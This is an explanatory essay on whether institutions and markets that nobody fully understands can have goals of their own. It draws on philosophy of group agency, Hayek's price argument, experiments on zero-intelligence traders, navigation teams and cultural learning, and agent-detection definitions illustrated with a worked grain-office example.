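# Can a system of human institutions that nobody understands have goals of its own?

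## What would it mean for a system of institutions to have its own goals?

Group agency is the capacity of a group of people, such as a company, a court or a state, to have goals and act on them as a single agent. Philosophers disagree about whether any group has this capacity, or whether "what a company wants" is only shorthand for what some people in it want. The question is harder when the people running a system do not understand it. Banks, courts, tax offices and markets depend on one another in ways that no official or trader could fully describe, yet together they keep working, and to an outsider they can seem to push toward a particular outcome.

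Sociologists generally use "institution" for complex social forms that reproduce themselves, such as governments, universities, corporations and legal systems. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Institutions*, an institution of this kind is a structure of roles, each with its tasks and rules, and people fill the roles for a time and then leave. Institutions also combine into larger systems. Capitalism is in large part a system of organisations, and much of a government's work is organising other institutions.

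In *Institutional Behavior* (1933), the social psychologist Floyd Allport tells a story about a faculty meeting at a large university. The professors have just adopted a new administrative policy, and an older dean remarks that it may be hard on some people but will serve the best interests of the institution. A young instructor asks whether he means the students. The dean doesn't mean the students, the faculty and students together, the trustees, or the Chancellor. By now annoyed, he can only repeat that he means the institution.

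Allport thought the dean had no answer because there was none. He listed what makes up a university: the students, professors and officials with their habits towards one another, the graduates and townspeople who respect its diplomas, the feelings attached to its songs and colours, and the buildings and equipment. He found nothing beyond these that fosters learning or sets standards, which teachers and deans do in the university's name. The university outlives its members, but on his account this means only that newcomers pick up their predecessors' habits and keep the name. Staff and students may believe in something more, and that belief may change how they behave, but this doesn't show that the thing exists, since the Greeks' belief in Zeus also changed their behaviour.

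The inventory proves less than Allport wanted. A list of a brain's parts would include neurons but nothing that has the person's desires, yet the person has them. The philosopher Christian List draws this comparison in *Three kinds of collective attitudes*. A human being's beliefs and desires belong to the whole person, not to any particular set of neurons, and a group's might belong to the whole group in the same way. Allport's remark about his lawn mower is harder to answer. He wrote that the machine runs better when oiled, but the interest in its running smoothly is the owner's. The mower does nothing when it needs oil. If it had a friction gauge and drove itself to the oil can whenever the reading rose, it would be less obvious that the interest was only the owner's, and a definition of a goal has to explain why.

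### Agents, goals and representations

The philosopher Philip Pettit, who wrote *Group Agency* (2011) with List, uses a simple robot to show what an agent needs. The robot watches over some bottles on a surface. When a bottle lies on its side, the robot rolls over to it on wheels, grasps it and sets it upright. Bottles differ in size and shape and fall at different distances and in different directions, so no single fixed movement will do. The robot has to register the particulars of each case and adjust. (In another version of the example it puts fallen objects in a bin, and the same points hold.)

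The robot's goal is for the bottles to be upright. A goal is a condition that a system acts to bring about when it is absent, using different means in different circumstances. When a bottle falls, a state inside the robot changes and steers the arm. That state is a representation, which is an internal state that varies with some condition in the world and guides action. Representations can be wrong. If a shadow triggers the sensor, the robot will reach for a bottle that is not there, but its movement still makes sense given what it registered. An agent is a system organised to pursue goals based on representations of its surroundings.

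List deliberately leaves flesh and consciousness out of this account, and he accepts that even a thermostat may count as a trivial agent. A group agent is then a group that is itself an agent, with goals that need not be those of its members. For a university to have the goal of full lecture halls, something in it, perhaps the enrolment figures, would have to vary with the number of students. When the number fell, the university would have to respond with recruitment, new courses or lower fees, depending on the cause.

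Other philosophers require much more of an agent. *A three-dimensional typology of agency for advanced AI systems* (Fourie, 2026) summarises the enactivist view, which grounds agency in the biological organisation of living things. On this view, an agent must mark itself off from its surroundings without an observer's help, and what counts as success for it must depend on what it needs to keep existing. Pettit's robot seems to fail this test, since it loses nothing when a bottle stays down. The thin definition is more useful for groups because it lets us investigate whether they qualify. But thermostats and robots also meet it, and whether anything is good or bad for a group, as the dean supposed, remains a separate question.

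### What a goal is not

Four other things often pass for goals when people talk about society.

A system can produce an outcome without having it as a goal. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Shared Agency* gives the example of severe environmental damage that many people cause as a side effect of their own projects. No single polluter has enough impact to intend damage on that scale, and the polluters together are too loosely connected to intend anything. If the damage stopped, nothing would act to resume it.

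A system that tends to settle at an equilibrium is easier to mistake for one with a goal, because it returns to the same state after a disturbance. In an equilibrium, nobody gains by changing their behaviour alone. List reports that the political scientist Gerry Mackie analysed footbinding, which lasted about a thousand years in China, as an equilibrium of this kind. A family that gave it up alone risked its daughter's chances of marriage, so it had reason to resume the practice. Each family was responding to other families, and no part of the system had to track how common footbinding was and act to keep it common. Mackie credits the end of the practice to associations of parents who publicly pledged not to bind their daughters' feet or let their sons marry women with bound feet. Once enough families expected others to stop, the concern for marriage that had sustained footbinding gave them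 a reason to abandon it.

A function is an effect that explains why a thing exists or persists, whether or not anything aims at it. The definition goes back to the philosopher Larry Wright, who set two conditions: the thing is there because it has the effect, and the effect is a consequence of its being there. For example, the heart is there because it circulates blood, and blood circulates because the heart is there. *The functions of institutions* (Hindriks and Guala, 2019) applies the idea to money. Ann produces meat and wants vegetables, but Bob, who grows vegetables, doesn't want meat, so they can't barter. Money lets Ann buy the vegetables, and this benefit helps explain why societies keep using money. Bob need not care whether exchange is efficient; he takes Ann's coins because he expects to spend them.

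Whether an effect is a function depends on what it explains. George Herbert Mead observed that hostility towards a lawbreaker unites a community. Robert Merton, in a passage that appears in *Sociological Theory*, treats this as a latent function of punishment, meaning an effect that the punishers do not intend. By Wright's conditions, the solidarity counts as a function only if it helps to keep punishment going. The philosopher John Searle objects to the whole approach. According to Hindriks and Guala, he holds that there are no functions in nature and that people assign them according to what they value. On this view, hearts have the function of pumping blood because we value life.

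In assignment, a designer gives a thing a purpose. Suppose Ann and Bob, now as drivers, keep meeting at a crossroads. They could agree that one of them always stops, which is unfair, or they could each toss a coin, which leads to crashes. The town puts up a traffic light, and "stop if red, go if green" lets both of them through safely. The light's purpose is safe passage, but that purpose is the town's, and an engineer has to notice when the bulb fails. A designer can also build something that does have a goal, as the maker of Pettit's robot did, and the designer's goal may differ from the thing's. The maker might want to win a prize, while the robot only sets bottles upright.

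All of these can look alike when nothing disturbs the system, so observers need to test how it behaves when they put obstacles in its way.

### Whose goal is "the group's goal"?

Someone who says that a university's goal is to rise in the rankings may mean that its members want this. The philosopher Anthony Quinton thought that ascribing a mental state to a group is "always an indirect way of ascribing such predicates to its members". List distinguishes two versions of this idea. In an aggregate attitude, an observer combines what individuals think, by majority or some other rule, and the individuals need not see themselves as a group. In a common attitude, everyone holds the view, everyone believes that the others hold it, everyone believes that the others believe this, and so on. Neither version requires any agent besides the individuals.

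The speaker may instead mean that somebody has assigned the goal to the university. A founder may have written it into a charter, or a court may treat the university as having intended something. Manuel Velasquez, a critic of corporate agency whom Fourie discusses, calls the court's practice prescriptive "as-if" intentionality, in which people declare that they will deal with an entity as though it had intentions. Assigned goals are also compatible with Allport's view of institutions.

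The remaining claim, and the only one in dispute, is that the university itself has a goal that no member holds. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on shared agency describes a graduate student whose rocket research the United States funds in order to win the space race. The student does not care about the space race and wants a career and a mortgage, but officials in Washington presumably did want to win it. Allport had already argued that when an institution's purpose is not shared by all its members, it is the purpose of a leader or a small privileged group. A counterexample would need an institution whose leaders do not hold its goal either.

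A goal also doesn't belong to a group merely because no individual holds it. List discusses attitudes that people falsely attribute to one another. A population may unanimously hate its government and still obey, because each person believes that the others support it. Students on American campuses have overestimated how comfortable their fellow students are with heavy drinking, and the drinking may persist for that reason. In each case, few or none of the individuals share the apparent collective preference, but their false beliefs about one another explain it completely. For the goal to belong to the group, the group's organisation must play the role that the sensor and the arm play in the robot.

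### How much can the members fail to understand?

"Nobody understands the system" can mean at least three things. The weakest is that each member knows part of the system and nobody knows the whole. At Allport's university, the treasurer knows the payroll and the professors know their courses, but nobody could describe everything that goes on there. The university may still have an office that keeps a list of its aims and checks decisions against it.

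Under the "no tracking" condition, no person or department keeps track of what the system as a whole is committed to. At a university, for example, one committee settles admissions, another settles pay, and a third approves buildings. Everyone knows that the university has aims of some sort, but nobody asks what the committees' decisions add up to. The strongest condition is "no awareness", in which no member knows that the system as a whole pursues anything. For example, the marriage and inheritance customs of a group of villages might together keep the population within what the land can feed, by different means in good and bad years, while the villagers think only that they are honouring their ancestors.

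An argument that succeeds for one of these conditions may fail for another. Partial knowledge is ordinary in any large organisation and does not prevent a group from having goals, since a few people at the centre can watch over them. With no tracking, coherence becomes a problem, because majority votes on connected questions can produce contradictory judgements (the discursive dilemma) that nobody is in a position to notice. With no awareness, members cannot deliberately repair the system as a whole, so whatever keeps it on course would have to come from elsewhere, such as past selection or a designer who has left.

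If nobody understands a system of institutions, that both helps and hurts the case that it has a group mind. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on shared agency raises the worry that a group may look rational only because each member is trying to keep it so. In that case the members' intentions explain the coherence, and there is no need for a group mind. Members who don't understand the system can't keep it coherent in this way, so their intentions can't explain its coherence. But the system then also lacks the most familiar way in which groups stay coherent.

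### The main positions

Individualists hold that only persons have goals. Quinton, Allport and Velasquez are individualists, and Velasquez holds that intentions literally exist only in conscious minds. One objection to individualism is that the US Supreme Court acts and outlives its judges. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on institutions, Kirk Ludwig answers that the Court is the group of everyone who is ever a justice, and that what it does at a given time is what the justices of that time do.

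Realists about group agents hold that some groups have goals as literally as people do. Peter French argued that a corporation's organisational chart and decision rules turn the acts of individuals into a corporate decision. List, in later work cited by Fourie, argues that the social sciences could not make sense of firms, courts and states without treating them as goal-directed. As Spiegel (2026) points out, List and Pettit argue from concepts and logic, whereas Michael Tomasello draws on experiments on cooperation, so their case still needs evidence that particular organisations fit the description. Realists also disagree about how much members must know. Hans Bernhard Schmid thinks that a group mind requires each member to be aware of the group as "us", which would exclude any system whose members do not know that it has goals.

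Other philosophers ask whether it is useful to describe a system as having goals. Daniel Dennett's "intentional stance" means predicting a thing's behaviour by treating it as having beliefs and goals. Interpretationism holds that a system is an agent if treating it as one explains and predicts its behaviour better than the alternatives. Instrumentalism, which the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Collective Intentionality* lists among the accounts of group belief, allows that such talk can be useful without being literally true. List's realism also relies on explanatory success, but he takes that success as evidence of a fact about the group, whereas interpretationists think there is no further fact to find. Neither view would support attributing goals to a group if its members' individual aims predicted its behaviour just as well.

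## How can people run a process that none of them understands?

Systems that nobody understands can still work, which is part of why the dispute about group goals matters for them. The philosopher Daniel Dennett's phrase "competence without comprehension" means doing something well without grasping how or why it works, as a child does who speaks grammatically but can't state a rule of grammar. In a group, every member may understand their own part while nobody understands what the parts achieve together. Economists, anthropologists and psychologists have described several ways this happens, with evidence ranging from an invented example to controlled experiments.

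### Prices

The economist Friedrich Hayek gave the best-known explanation in *The Use of Knowledge in Society* (1945), an argument against central planning. He held that the knowledge an economy needs never exists in one place. A shipper knows which steamers are sailing half empty, and an estate agent knows which opportunities have just come up. Much of this knowledge is lost in statistics, because statisticians have to lump together things that differ in location and quality.

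Hayek imagined that somebody finds a new use for tin, or that one of the sources of tin disappears. Either way, tin becomes more expensive. A manufacturer who buys it doesn't need to know which happened. He uses less tin or switches to a substitute. Demand for the substitute then rises, so its other users look for substitutes of their own, and the adjustment spreads to everything made from these materials. Tens of thousands of people end up using tin more sparingly, though perhaps only a handful know why it is scarce. Hayek compared them to an engineer who watches the hands of a few dials. "The whole acts as one market", he wrote, because although none of the traders surveys the whole field, their limited fields of vision overlap enough to pass the information along.

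Hayek made up the tin example and offered no data for it. He also conceded that the adjustments are probably never perfect and that the system works less well when prices are rigid. The individual steps are easy to believe, since each requires only a buyer who notices his costs. It is harder to show that together they lead to a good use of tin, because an observer would need to know the best use, and Hayek himself argued that nobody has that information.

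No office keeps track of where all the tin users' adjustments are leading, so the market also meets the "no tracking" condition. It doesn't fully meet the "no awareness" condition. Hayek thought that people had stumbled upon the price system without understanding it, and that those who follow prices usually don't know why they are led to act as they do. But many buyers know in general terms that high prices make people economise, and their knowing this doesn't make the market work any worse.

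### Market rules

In an experimental market, the experimenter sets every trader's costs and values, and so can calculate the best possible outcome. In *Allocative Efficiency of Markets with Zero-Intelligence Traders*, Gode and Sunder (1993) replaced the human traders in such a market with computer programs that made random bids and offers, to find out how much the market's success depends on its traders.

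The programs traded in a continuous double auction. *Individual Rationality and Market Efficiency* (2007) sets out the rules. Buyers may submit bids and sellers may submit asking prices at any time. A seller who asks no more than the highest current bid sells at that bid, and a buyer who bids at least the lowest current asking price buys at that price. Gode and Sunder added one budget constraint, under which no buyer could pay more than the item was worth to it and no seller could accept less than its costs.

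Economists measure a market's allocative efficiency by the share of the possible gains from trade that the traders obtain. If a buyer values an item at 100 and a seller can supply it for 60, their trade produces a gain of 40, however they split it. With the budget constraint, the random programs' efficiency was "close to 100 percent". Gode and Sunder concluded that the efficiency of a double auction comes largely from its structure, regardless of the traders' motives, intelligence or ability to learn.

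Random bids can do so well because the constraint rules out every trade that would destroy value and favours the traders with the most to gain. Suppose the lowest asking price is 60, one buyer values the item at 100 and another at 70, and each is equally likely to bid any amount up to its own valuation. The first buyer will bid 60 or more about 40 per cent of the time, and the second only about 14 per cent. The item will probably go to the buyer who values it more, although neither program has any information about the other.

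A market can be highly efficient even when its prices are far from competitive. Suppose two buyers each value an item at 100, and four sellers could each supply one for 50. Because there are more sellers than buyers, competition should push the price down towards 50. Random programs don't deliberately undercut one another, so they may trade at any price between 50 and 100. The two trades still produce the full gain of 100, so the market is perfectly efficient, but the buyers may pay far more than the competitive price. *Importance of Being Intelligent* (Sunder, 2022) distinguishes market outcomes that are robust to the traders' intelligence from those that are sensitive to it.

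The label "zero intelligence" is also slightly misleading. According to *Is individual rationality essential to market price formation?* (2009), the programs are more rational than economists had believed. They don't look for the best available deal, but they never make a trade that leaves them worse off, and they would need more cognitive skills if the model dropped some of its simplifying assumptions. The programmers built in the small amount of good sense that the market needed, which in a real market has to come from banks, creditors and the traders' own caution.

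The programs fully meet the "no awareness" condition, since they represent nothing about the market, though they are not people. The experiment shows that a market can allocate goods well without any trader understanding it, but it doesn't show that a whole society could run this way.

### Division of labour

The rules of the auction stayed fixed, but organisations often have to change how they work. People usually credit such changes to a designer, or to members who thought the problem through. The cognitive scientist Hutchins (1991) disputed this in *Organizing Work by Adaptation*, citing an incident involving the navigation team of a large navy ship.

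While a naval vessel is under way, its navigation team charts where the ship has been and where it is heading. Near land, sailors sight landmarks and report their bearings, and a plotter draws each bearing as a line on the chart. The lines cross at the ship's position. As one ship was entering a harbour, a breakdown disabled its gyrocompass, which gives directions relative to true north. A navigator who has to use a magnetic compass instead must correct each bearing for the difference between magnetic and true north and for the ship's own magnetism. The team suddenly had more arithmetic to do while the ship kept moving.

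Hutchins reports that the team searched rather chaotically through different ways of doing and dividing the calculation before settling into a stable arrangement of the kind one would hope a designer could produce. The team made some of the changes through conscious reflection, but the new division of mental work arose without it, as individuals adapted to what seemed to be needed at their own positions.

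Suppose one sailor can't keep up and passes on a number before finishing the sum. The colleague who receives it finishes the sum because the plotter is waiting. If this saves time, they do the same on the next round, and soon each expects it of the other, though neither proposed it.

Hutchins concluded that the organisation discovered the solution before any of the participants did. *Cognition in the Wild*, his later book on navigation, argues more generally that systems in which people divide cognitive work may have cognitive properties of their own. An individualist can accept most of this, because an effective arrangement can exist before anyone notices it, and the individual sailors' adjustments can explain how it arose. Calling this a discovery by the organisation also suggests that the organisation was looking for something, and the sailors were certainly looking for a way to plot their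 position.

The sailors also understood a great deal. AcaWiki's *The technology of team navigation*, a summary of an earlier paper by Hutchins, describes how navigators work their way through different positions and so learn one another's jobs. They can see what their colleagues are doing and step in when something goes wrong, and Hutchins attributes the robustness of the work to this overlap in knowledge. The case therefore shows, at most, people running a process they partly understood. For a while nobody kept track of how the team was dividing the calculation, but everyone knew what the calculation was for. It is also a single episode on one ship, so it shows that an unplanned reorganisation can succeed, but not how often.

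### Inherited practice

Practices can also improve over generations. People copy their predecessors and keep the changes that help, and over time they may arrive at a very good bow or kayak without knowing why it is good. Hayek similarly argued that in social life people rely on rules and symbols whose meaning they don't understand. Some anthropologists think that human technology owes more to this process than to reasoning about causes.

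Maxime Derex and his colleagues tested the idea with French university students in a 2019 experiment, which Scientific American covered in *Humans Can Improve Technology without Really Understanding It*. The students had to make a wheel roll down a one-metre sloping track as fast as possible. They could set a weight at any of 12 positions on each of the wheel's four spokes, which allowed 20,736 combinations. They worked in 14 chains of five students who never met. Each student had five attempts, and the next student in the chain saw the last two settings and the speeds they had produced. Each student's pay depended on their own results and their successor's.

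Two properties of the wheel determined its speed. When the weights were close to the axle, the wheel had a low moment of inertia, so it took less force to speed up. When the centre of mass was high and to the right, the wheel started faster. The two conflict to some extent, because raising the centre of mass means moving a weight outwards. To measure understanding, the researchers showed each student ten pairs of wheels and asked which wheel in each pair would be faster, or whether the two would be equally fast.

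On their last attempts, the first students in the chains built wheels that averaged about 124 metres per hour, and the fifth students' wheels averaged about 146. The fastest possible wheel would have reached about 154, so the chains closed roughly 70 per cent of the gap between the first students' average and the maximum. Understanding did not improve, with an average score of 4.6 out of 10 for the first students and 4.5 for the fifth. Random guessing would average about 3.3.

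In another 14 chains, the students could also write down a theory of how the wheel worked and pass it on. Their wheels improved at about the same rate. Most of the theories covered only one of the two properties or neither. Students who inherited a theory about inertia got better at the questions on inertia and worse at those on the centre of mass, while theories about the centre of mass had the opposite effect. These students had tried a narrower range of wheels, so they had less chance to see what their theory left out.

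Other researchers think that technical reasoning played a larger part than this suggests. Olivier Morin of the Max Planck Institute for the Science of Human History praised the study but told Scientific American that an imperfect understanding of causes is still an understanding. "Learners do not tinker at random to produce pointless techniques," he said, noting that the students had avoided changes that would have made the wheel worse in both respects. The data support him, because most of the wheels had their centre of mass in the middle or in the favourable upper-right area, and Derex's team accepts that this selective search sped up the improvement. The students' understanding scores were also above chance from the beginning. The experiment therefore shows that a technique can improve while understanding stays the same, which is a weaker result than improvement with no understanding at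 all.

The students' ignorance also differs from that of the tin users. They did not know why some wheels were fast, but they all knew that the aim of the chain was to produce a fast one, and they could see from a timer how well they had done. They therefore understood part of the system as a whole. Office staff who follow an inherited procedure they can't explain are in a similar position, as long as they can tell whether it works.

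### Fragmented reasoning

A group might also be able to solve a problem by reasoning when each member sees only part of it. The research organisation Ought tested this idea, which it called factored cognition, partly because it was interested in making AI systems safe.

*Solving math problems by relay* (Goldhaber and Evans, 2020) describes an experiment in which 103 programmers worked on mathematical programming puzzles in relay. Each had ten minutes with a puzzle before handing over their notes and code to somebody who had not seen it. One of these programmers working alone would have needed between 20 and 90 minutes for a puzzle. The relays spent a total of 48 hours on 40 puzzles and solved four. Only 25 of the chains were longer than five people, and the researchers did not run a rigorous comparison with people working alone. The result suggests that people who are new to working in relay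 are bad at it, though practice might have helped them.

The longest chain had 41 players, who made substantial progress, but one incorrect line of code remained at the end because nobody could find it in ten minutes. One player recalled sometimes opening a ten-page document and spending the whole turn reading it. This player made the most progress when a predecessor had left a clear, self-contained next step, such as writing a fast test for prime numbers. But finding a bug often required understanding both the puzzle and the program.

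Ought also developed Mosaic, software that restricted what people could know. According to Ought's *Progress update* (2018), each workspace limited how many characters a participant could receive and send. The system still relied on some users, called oracles, who had full background information and answered the sub-questions from which the researchers expected to learn least.

Ought (2020) then reported an experiment on judging arguments. An expert read a film review and made a claim about it that was very likely true or very likely false. The expert supported the claim with subclaims and each subclaim with short quotations, and a second expert added quotations that might undermine them. The judges never saw the review. One judge might see the main claim and its subclaims, and another might see a single subclaim and its quotations. At least four people judged each step, and the procedure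 accepted a claim only if every step passed.

People who saw only the main claim did no better than chance. With the full arguments, the procedure classified 34 of 49 claims correctly (69 per cent). It accepted 11 claims, 10 of which were true, but rejected 14 of the 24 true ones. These figures overstate the method's accuracy, because the researchers chose how to combine the judgements after seeing the data. With another plausible setting, accuracy fell to 59 per cent, and rejecting every claim would have scored 51 per cent. Judges who assessed the same step disagreed widely. Simpler arguments, which had quotations but no subclaims, reached 65 per cent, and the experiment was too small to show whether adding subclaims helped.

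Most of the false claims that got through had a gap that was hard to see from any one position. In one case, the expert claimed that a film was about high-school activists and quoted phrases that called them "kids" and "brats". The review made clear that they were adults, but the evidence was scattered throughout the text, and no short quotation could convey it. In another case, the judges missed the difference between the main claim, that the reviewer was glad a film's political statement was spreading, and the subclaims, which showed only that the reviewer was glad the film was spreading despite a ban in China.

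Dividing intellectual work doesn't always go badly. Aghayi and LaToza studied software development split into very small tasks and found no significant difference in code quality. A lot seems to depend on whether people can recognise success and failure from their own part of the work. A tin buyer can see his own costs, and a student with a wheel can read a timer. But the relay players with the faulty line couldn't tell from their own part where the fault was, and a judge could approve a step without seeing what had been left out of it.

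These participants had only partial knowledge. Every relay player could read the puzzle, though they had little time to do so. In the film experiment, the experts had read the whole review, and the researchers had designed the procedure and knew its purpose.

### Competence and goals

In all the cases with human participants, each person understood their own task. The tin buyer knows how to keep his costs down, the sailor can take a bearing, and the judge can assess whether a quotation supports a statement. Even the man in John Searle's Chinese Room, who answers questions in Chinese by following a rule book without knowing the language, can tell one symbol from another. But nobody needs to understand how the tasks combine to produce the result. In this sense the competence belongs to the whole system, though it depends on the people in it understanding a good deal.

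A competent process may still have no goal of its own. After its equipment failed, the navigation team reached the same end by new means, as an agent would, but every sailor wanted to know where the ship was. The students wanted a fast wheel because Derex's team paid them for speed, and Ought wanted correct verdicts. In these cases the goal belongs to the people who take part in the process or set it up, and it doesn't become the process's own goal just because they don't understand how the process works.

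The market is different because nobody in it has to want an efficient outcome. Hayek denied that an order of this kind has a purpose, and the random traders give some support to his view. If someone removed the programs' budget constraint, they would keep bidding and start trading at a loss. Efficiency would fall, and nothing in the market would detect the fall or act to reverse it.

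## What behaviour would show that the system itself has a goal?

One crude test for whether a system has a goal is to spoil an outcome it has been producing and watch whether anything in the system acts to bring it back. Removing the random traders' budget constraint is such a test, and their market fails it. Passing would not prove that the system has a goal, since its members might restore the outcome for reasons of their own, or the system might restore it by luck. Philosophers and computer scientists have proposed stricter tests, which disagree about some simple cases.

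### Prediction

List and Pettit, like the philosopher Deborah Tollefsen, base their case for group agents on interpretationism. Moen (2019), in *Redundant Group Agency*, traces the idea to Dennett, who described three ways of predicting what a thing will do. From the physical stance, an observer uses the thing's physical make-up and the laws of nature. From the design stance, the observer assumes that the thing will work as its designer intended, so that pressing the "L" key on a keyboard puts an "L" on the screen. If someone has spilled water on the keyboard, that assumption may fail, and the observer should go back to the physical stance. From the intentional stance, the observer assumes that the thing is rational, works out what it ought to believe and want in its situation, and predicts that it will do whatever best serves those wants.

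In one of Dennett's examples, working out a chess computer's next move from its circuits would take an enormous amount of time, but a decent player can often guess the move by assuming that the computer knows the rules and wants to win. Tollefsen, List and Pettit treat groups in the same way, with the members in place of the circuits. A shopkeeper may correctly expect a supermarket chain to cut its prices when he opens a rival shop next door, without knowing who sets the prices or what that person wants.

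Korinek and Balwit (2022), in *Aligned with Whom?*, use a looser version. They count anything as an agent when it is useful to describe it as pursuing goals, and they include businesses, universities and governments. They accept that there is no sharp threshold and that the answer depends on context. For example, a robot may be an agent while it is working and a piece of metal when someone recycles it. On this view, a ministry might count as having goals to a lobbyist but not to the cleaner who works there. Interpretationists who require a goal description to predict better than its rivals leave less to the observer, because how well a description predicts depends on the system's behaviour.

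The comparison between members and circuits has a weakness, because members, unlike circuits, have wants. An observer can therefore take the intentional stance towards each member of a group, and Moen argues that this often predicts the group's behaviour better. Suppose a committee has to decide several connected questions, and one member cares far more about one of them than about the others. He may vote against his real opinion on a minor question to make the committee more likely to agree with him on the major one. If enough members do this, the committee may adopt a false belief that no rational agent with its evidence would hold. The members' incentives explain this mistake, but treating the committee as a single agent doesn't. Moen concludes that ascribing agency to groups reliably predicts their behaviour only under ideal circumstances.

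This objection is weaker against a system that nobody understands. A member can vote strategically only if he knows how his vote will affect the other decisions, and under the "no tracking" condition few members would know this. But treating the system as an agent may not work any better, since its behaviour may be hard to predict whether we look at its members or at the system as a whole.

### Patterns that survive change

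Pettit thinks that a system's pattern of agent-like behaviour must persist when the situation changes, as it does when the bottle robot copes with bottles of new shapes at new distances. The pattern must also persist when the system's parts change. If a university goes on recruiting students under a new rector, with new admissions staff and new forms, the pattern depends on how the university is organised and not on particular people.

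These two requirements exclude a puppet. A marionette can chase a toy mouse around a stage and follow it when it changes direction, but only because a puppeteer is watching. If a new puppeteer would rather make it dance, the chase ends, and nothing in the marionette tends to resume it. A government department that does whatever its minister wants is much like the marionette. According to Moen, a group under a dictator is not an agent in its own right, because its attitudes are the dictator's.

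A look-up table is harder to exclude. A machine could have an enormous list that pairs situations with suitable responses, and in every situation on the list it would behave exactly as an agent would. But the entries are independent, so if somebody erased one, the others would not compensate for it. The machine would also have no response to a situation that whoever wrote the list had left out. An office that ran entirely on a manual of precedents would have the same defect, however long the manual was.

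A machine that uses the table could behave perfectly, so ruling the table out requires knowing how the machine works inside. For a large system of institutions, perhaps nobody knows this. An observer who can't inspect the inside needs an experiment that would turn out differently if the system were using a table.

### The grain office

A town's grain office buys grain from farmers and supplies it to bakers. The council that founded the office wanted it to keep 90 days' supply in store, so it gave the clerks a formula for the price they post each month:

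price = 10 + 0.1 × (90 − S)

Here S is the stock, measured in days of supply. The bakers use 30 days' worth of grain each month. At a price of 10, the farmers sell exactly 30 days' worth, and for every coin above that they sell k days' worth more:

purchases = 30 + k × (price − 10)

A fire leaves 50 days' supply, which is a shortfall of 40. Let k be 5. The clerks post a price of 14, the farmers sell 50 days' worth, the bakers use 30, and the stock rises to 70. The next month the price is 12, the farmers sell 40 days' worth, and the stock rises to 80. The shortfall falls from 40 to 20 to 10.

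In general, each month's shortfall is the previous month's multiplied by (1 − 0.1k), so it shrinks as long as k lies between 0 and 20. The office can therefore cope with fires, bad harvests and a good deal of variation among farmers, and it can keep working when its clerks retire and others take over. It has something like a representation, since the price varies with the stock and guides what the farmers bring. The office looks a lot like Pettit's robot, except that it keeps a store full instead of keeping bottles upright.

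Now suppose that the farmers begin to hold back grain when the price rises, because they expect it to rise further, so that k is −5. After the same fire, the price of 14 brings in only 10 days' worth of grain, the stock drops to 30, and the shortfall grows to 60. The clerks raise the price to 16, the farmers sell nothing, and the bakers use the last of the grain, which leaves a shortfall of 90. A price of 6 in the first month would have brought in 50 days' worth, but the formula never gives a low price when stocks are low. The office adjusted the price to the stock each month but never changed the formula.

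Anything can be described as achieving some goal. The office can be said to have had the goal of following the formula, which it achieved perfectly, but in the same sense a rock achieves the goal of staying where it is. *Causal Foundations of Collective Agency* (Jørgensen, Weichwald and Hammond, 2026) discusses an even less informative case. Economists represent an agent's goals by a utility function, which assigns higher numbers to better outcomes. If every outcome gets the same number, no action is better than any other, and every possible behaviour is rational. Describing the office with such a function is consistent with anything the office might do, so it doesn't help predict what the office will do.

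Many goals can fit the same actions, so one can't work out an agent's goal from its actions alone, although Korinek and Balwit write that one can translate back and forth between the two. A fully specified goal does determine what the agent will do, except when several actions serve it equally well. While k stayed at 5, wanting a full store and wanting to follow the formula led to identical prices. They led to different prices only when the farmers changed.

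### When actions have different effects

*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) builds its definition of an agent on cases of this kind. It proposes that an agent is a system that would change its policy if its actions had different effects. A policy is the rule that connects what a system registers with what it does. The grain office's policy is its price formula. Kenton and colleagues wanted to identify agents in machine-learning systems for safety reasons, but their definition applies to any system.

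Their examples are a firm and a rock. A firm that sets its price to maximise profit would set a different price if it knew its customers had become more sensitive to price. A rock may happen to be the perfect size to block a pipe, but it would not grow if the pipe were wider. The grain office resembles the rock. Its formula would be ideal if k were 10, because it would eliminate any shortfall in a single month, but the formula stays the same whatever the value of k.

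The worked example is a mouse in the middle of three squares in a row, with cheese on the right with probability 0.9 and otherwise on the left. The floor is icy, so the mouse reaches the square it heads for with probability 0.75 and otherwise slips to the opposite one. If it heads right, its chance of finding the cheese is 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1, or 70 per cent, and if it heads left the chance is 30 per cent. The experimenters then move the cheese so that it is usually on the left, and let the mouse learn this over many trials. If it switches to heading left, its policy depends on what its actions bring about. Changing the ice would also test this. If the mouse slipped the wrong way most of the time, it would have to head left to end up on the right, just as the grain office would have to lower its price to buy more.

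The method can also separate what a system pursues for its own sake from what it pursues as a means. Suppose the experimenters hand out cheese at random, so that where the mouse is no longer affects whether it gets any. If the mouse then stops adjusting to the ice, it had been trying to reach a particular square only for the cheese. The experimenters can also carry the mouse to a random square whatever it does, so that its choices have no effect. If its choices still vary with the location of the cheese, something other than their effects must be causing the variation.

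An economist could look for similar evidence about a university. If the state replaced tuition fees with a fixed grant and the university then put much less effort into recruiting students, this would suggest that it had been pursuing money and recruiting students as a means of getting it. One such episode would be weak evidence, because governments rarely change one thing at a time. Kenton and colleagues prove that their procedure identifies agents correctly only under strong assumptions, including that every agent always acts optimally and that experimenters can alter each part of the system separately. These assumptions are reasonable for a software simulation but not remotely realistic for a society.

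The definition also requires that the system has a chance to find out about the change. If somebody secretly rewires a man's thermostat, he is still an agent even if he keeps turning the dial the wrong way for a minute. The grain office has had its chance, because its monthly stock figures show that the shortfall is growing, but nobody uses them to revise the formula.

On this definition, Pettit's robot isn't an agent, because its fixed program would go on flattening bottles if someone rewired its arm so that the signal for lifting made it push down. Kenton and colleagues conclude that a thermostat isn't an agent either. If the heater started to cool the room, the thermostat would still switch it on whenever the room was cold. But the designers would have built a different thermostat if they had known the heater would cool the room, so the thermostat and the process that created it together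 count as an agent. Kenton and colleagues take this to show that simple agents often owe much of their goal-directedness to whatever created them.

The grain office and its council together would count as having a goal for the same reason, if the council would have written a different formula for different farmers. The answer therefore depends on where we draw the boundary of the system. It also depends on whether the council still exists. A council that meets every year to revise the formula can still adapt it, but if the councillors died a century ago, we can say only that they would have written a different one.

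The two definitions support different predictions, though neither is mistaken. An institution that meets Pettit's will pursue an outcome under any conditions its rules can handle, while one that meets Kenton's will also abandon a rule that has stopped working. People who fear that a bureaucracy will get around any reform have Kenton's definition in mind, and evidence that the bureaucracy reliably follows its existing rules doesn't establish that it meets that definition.

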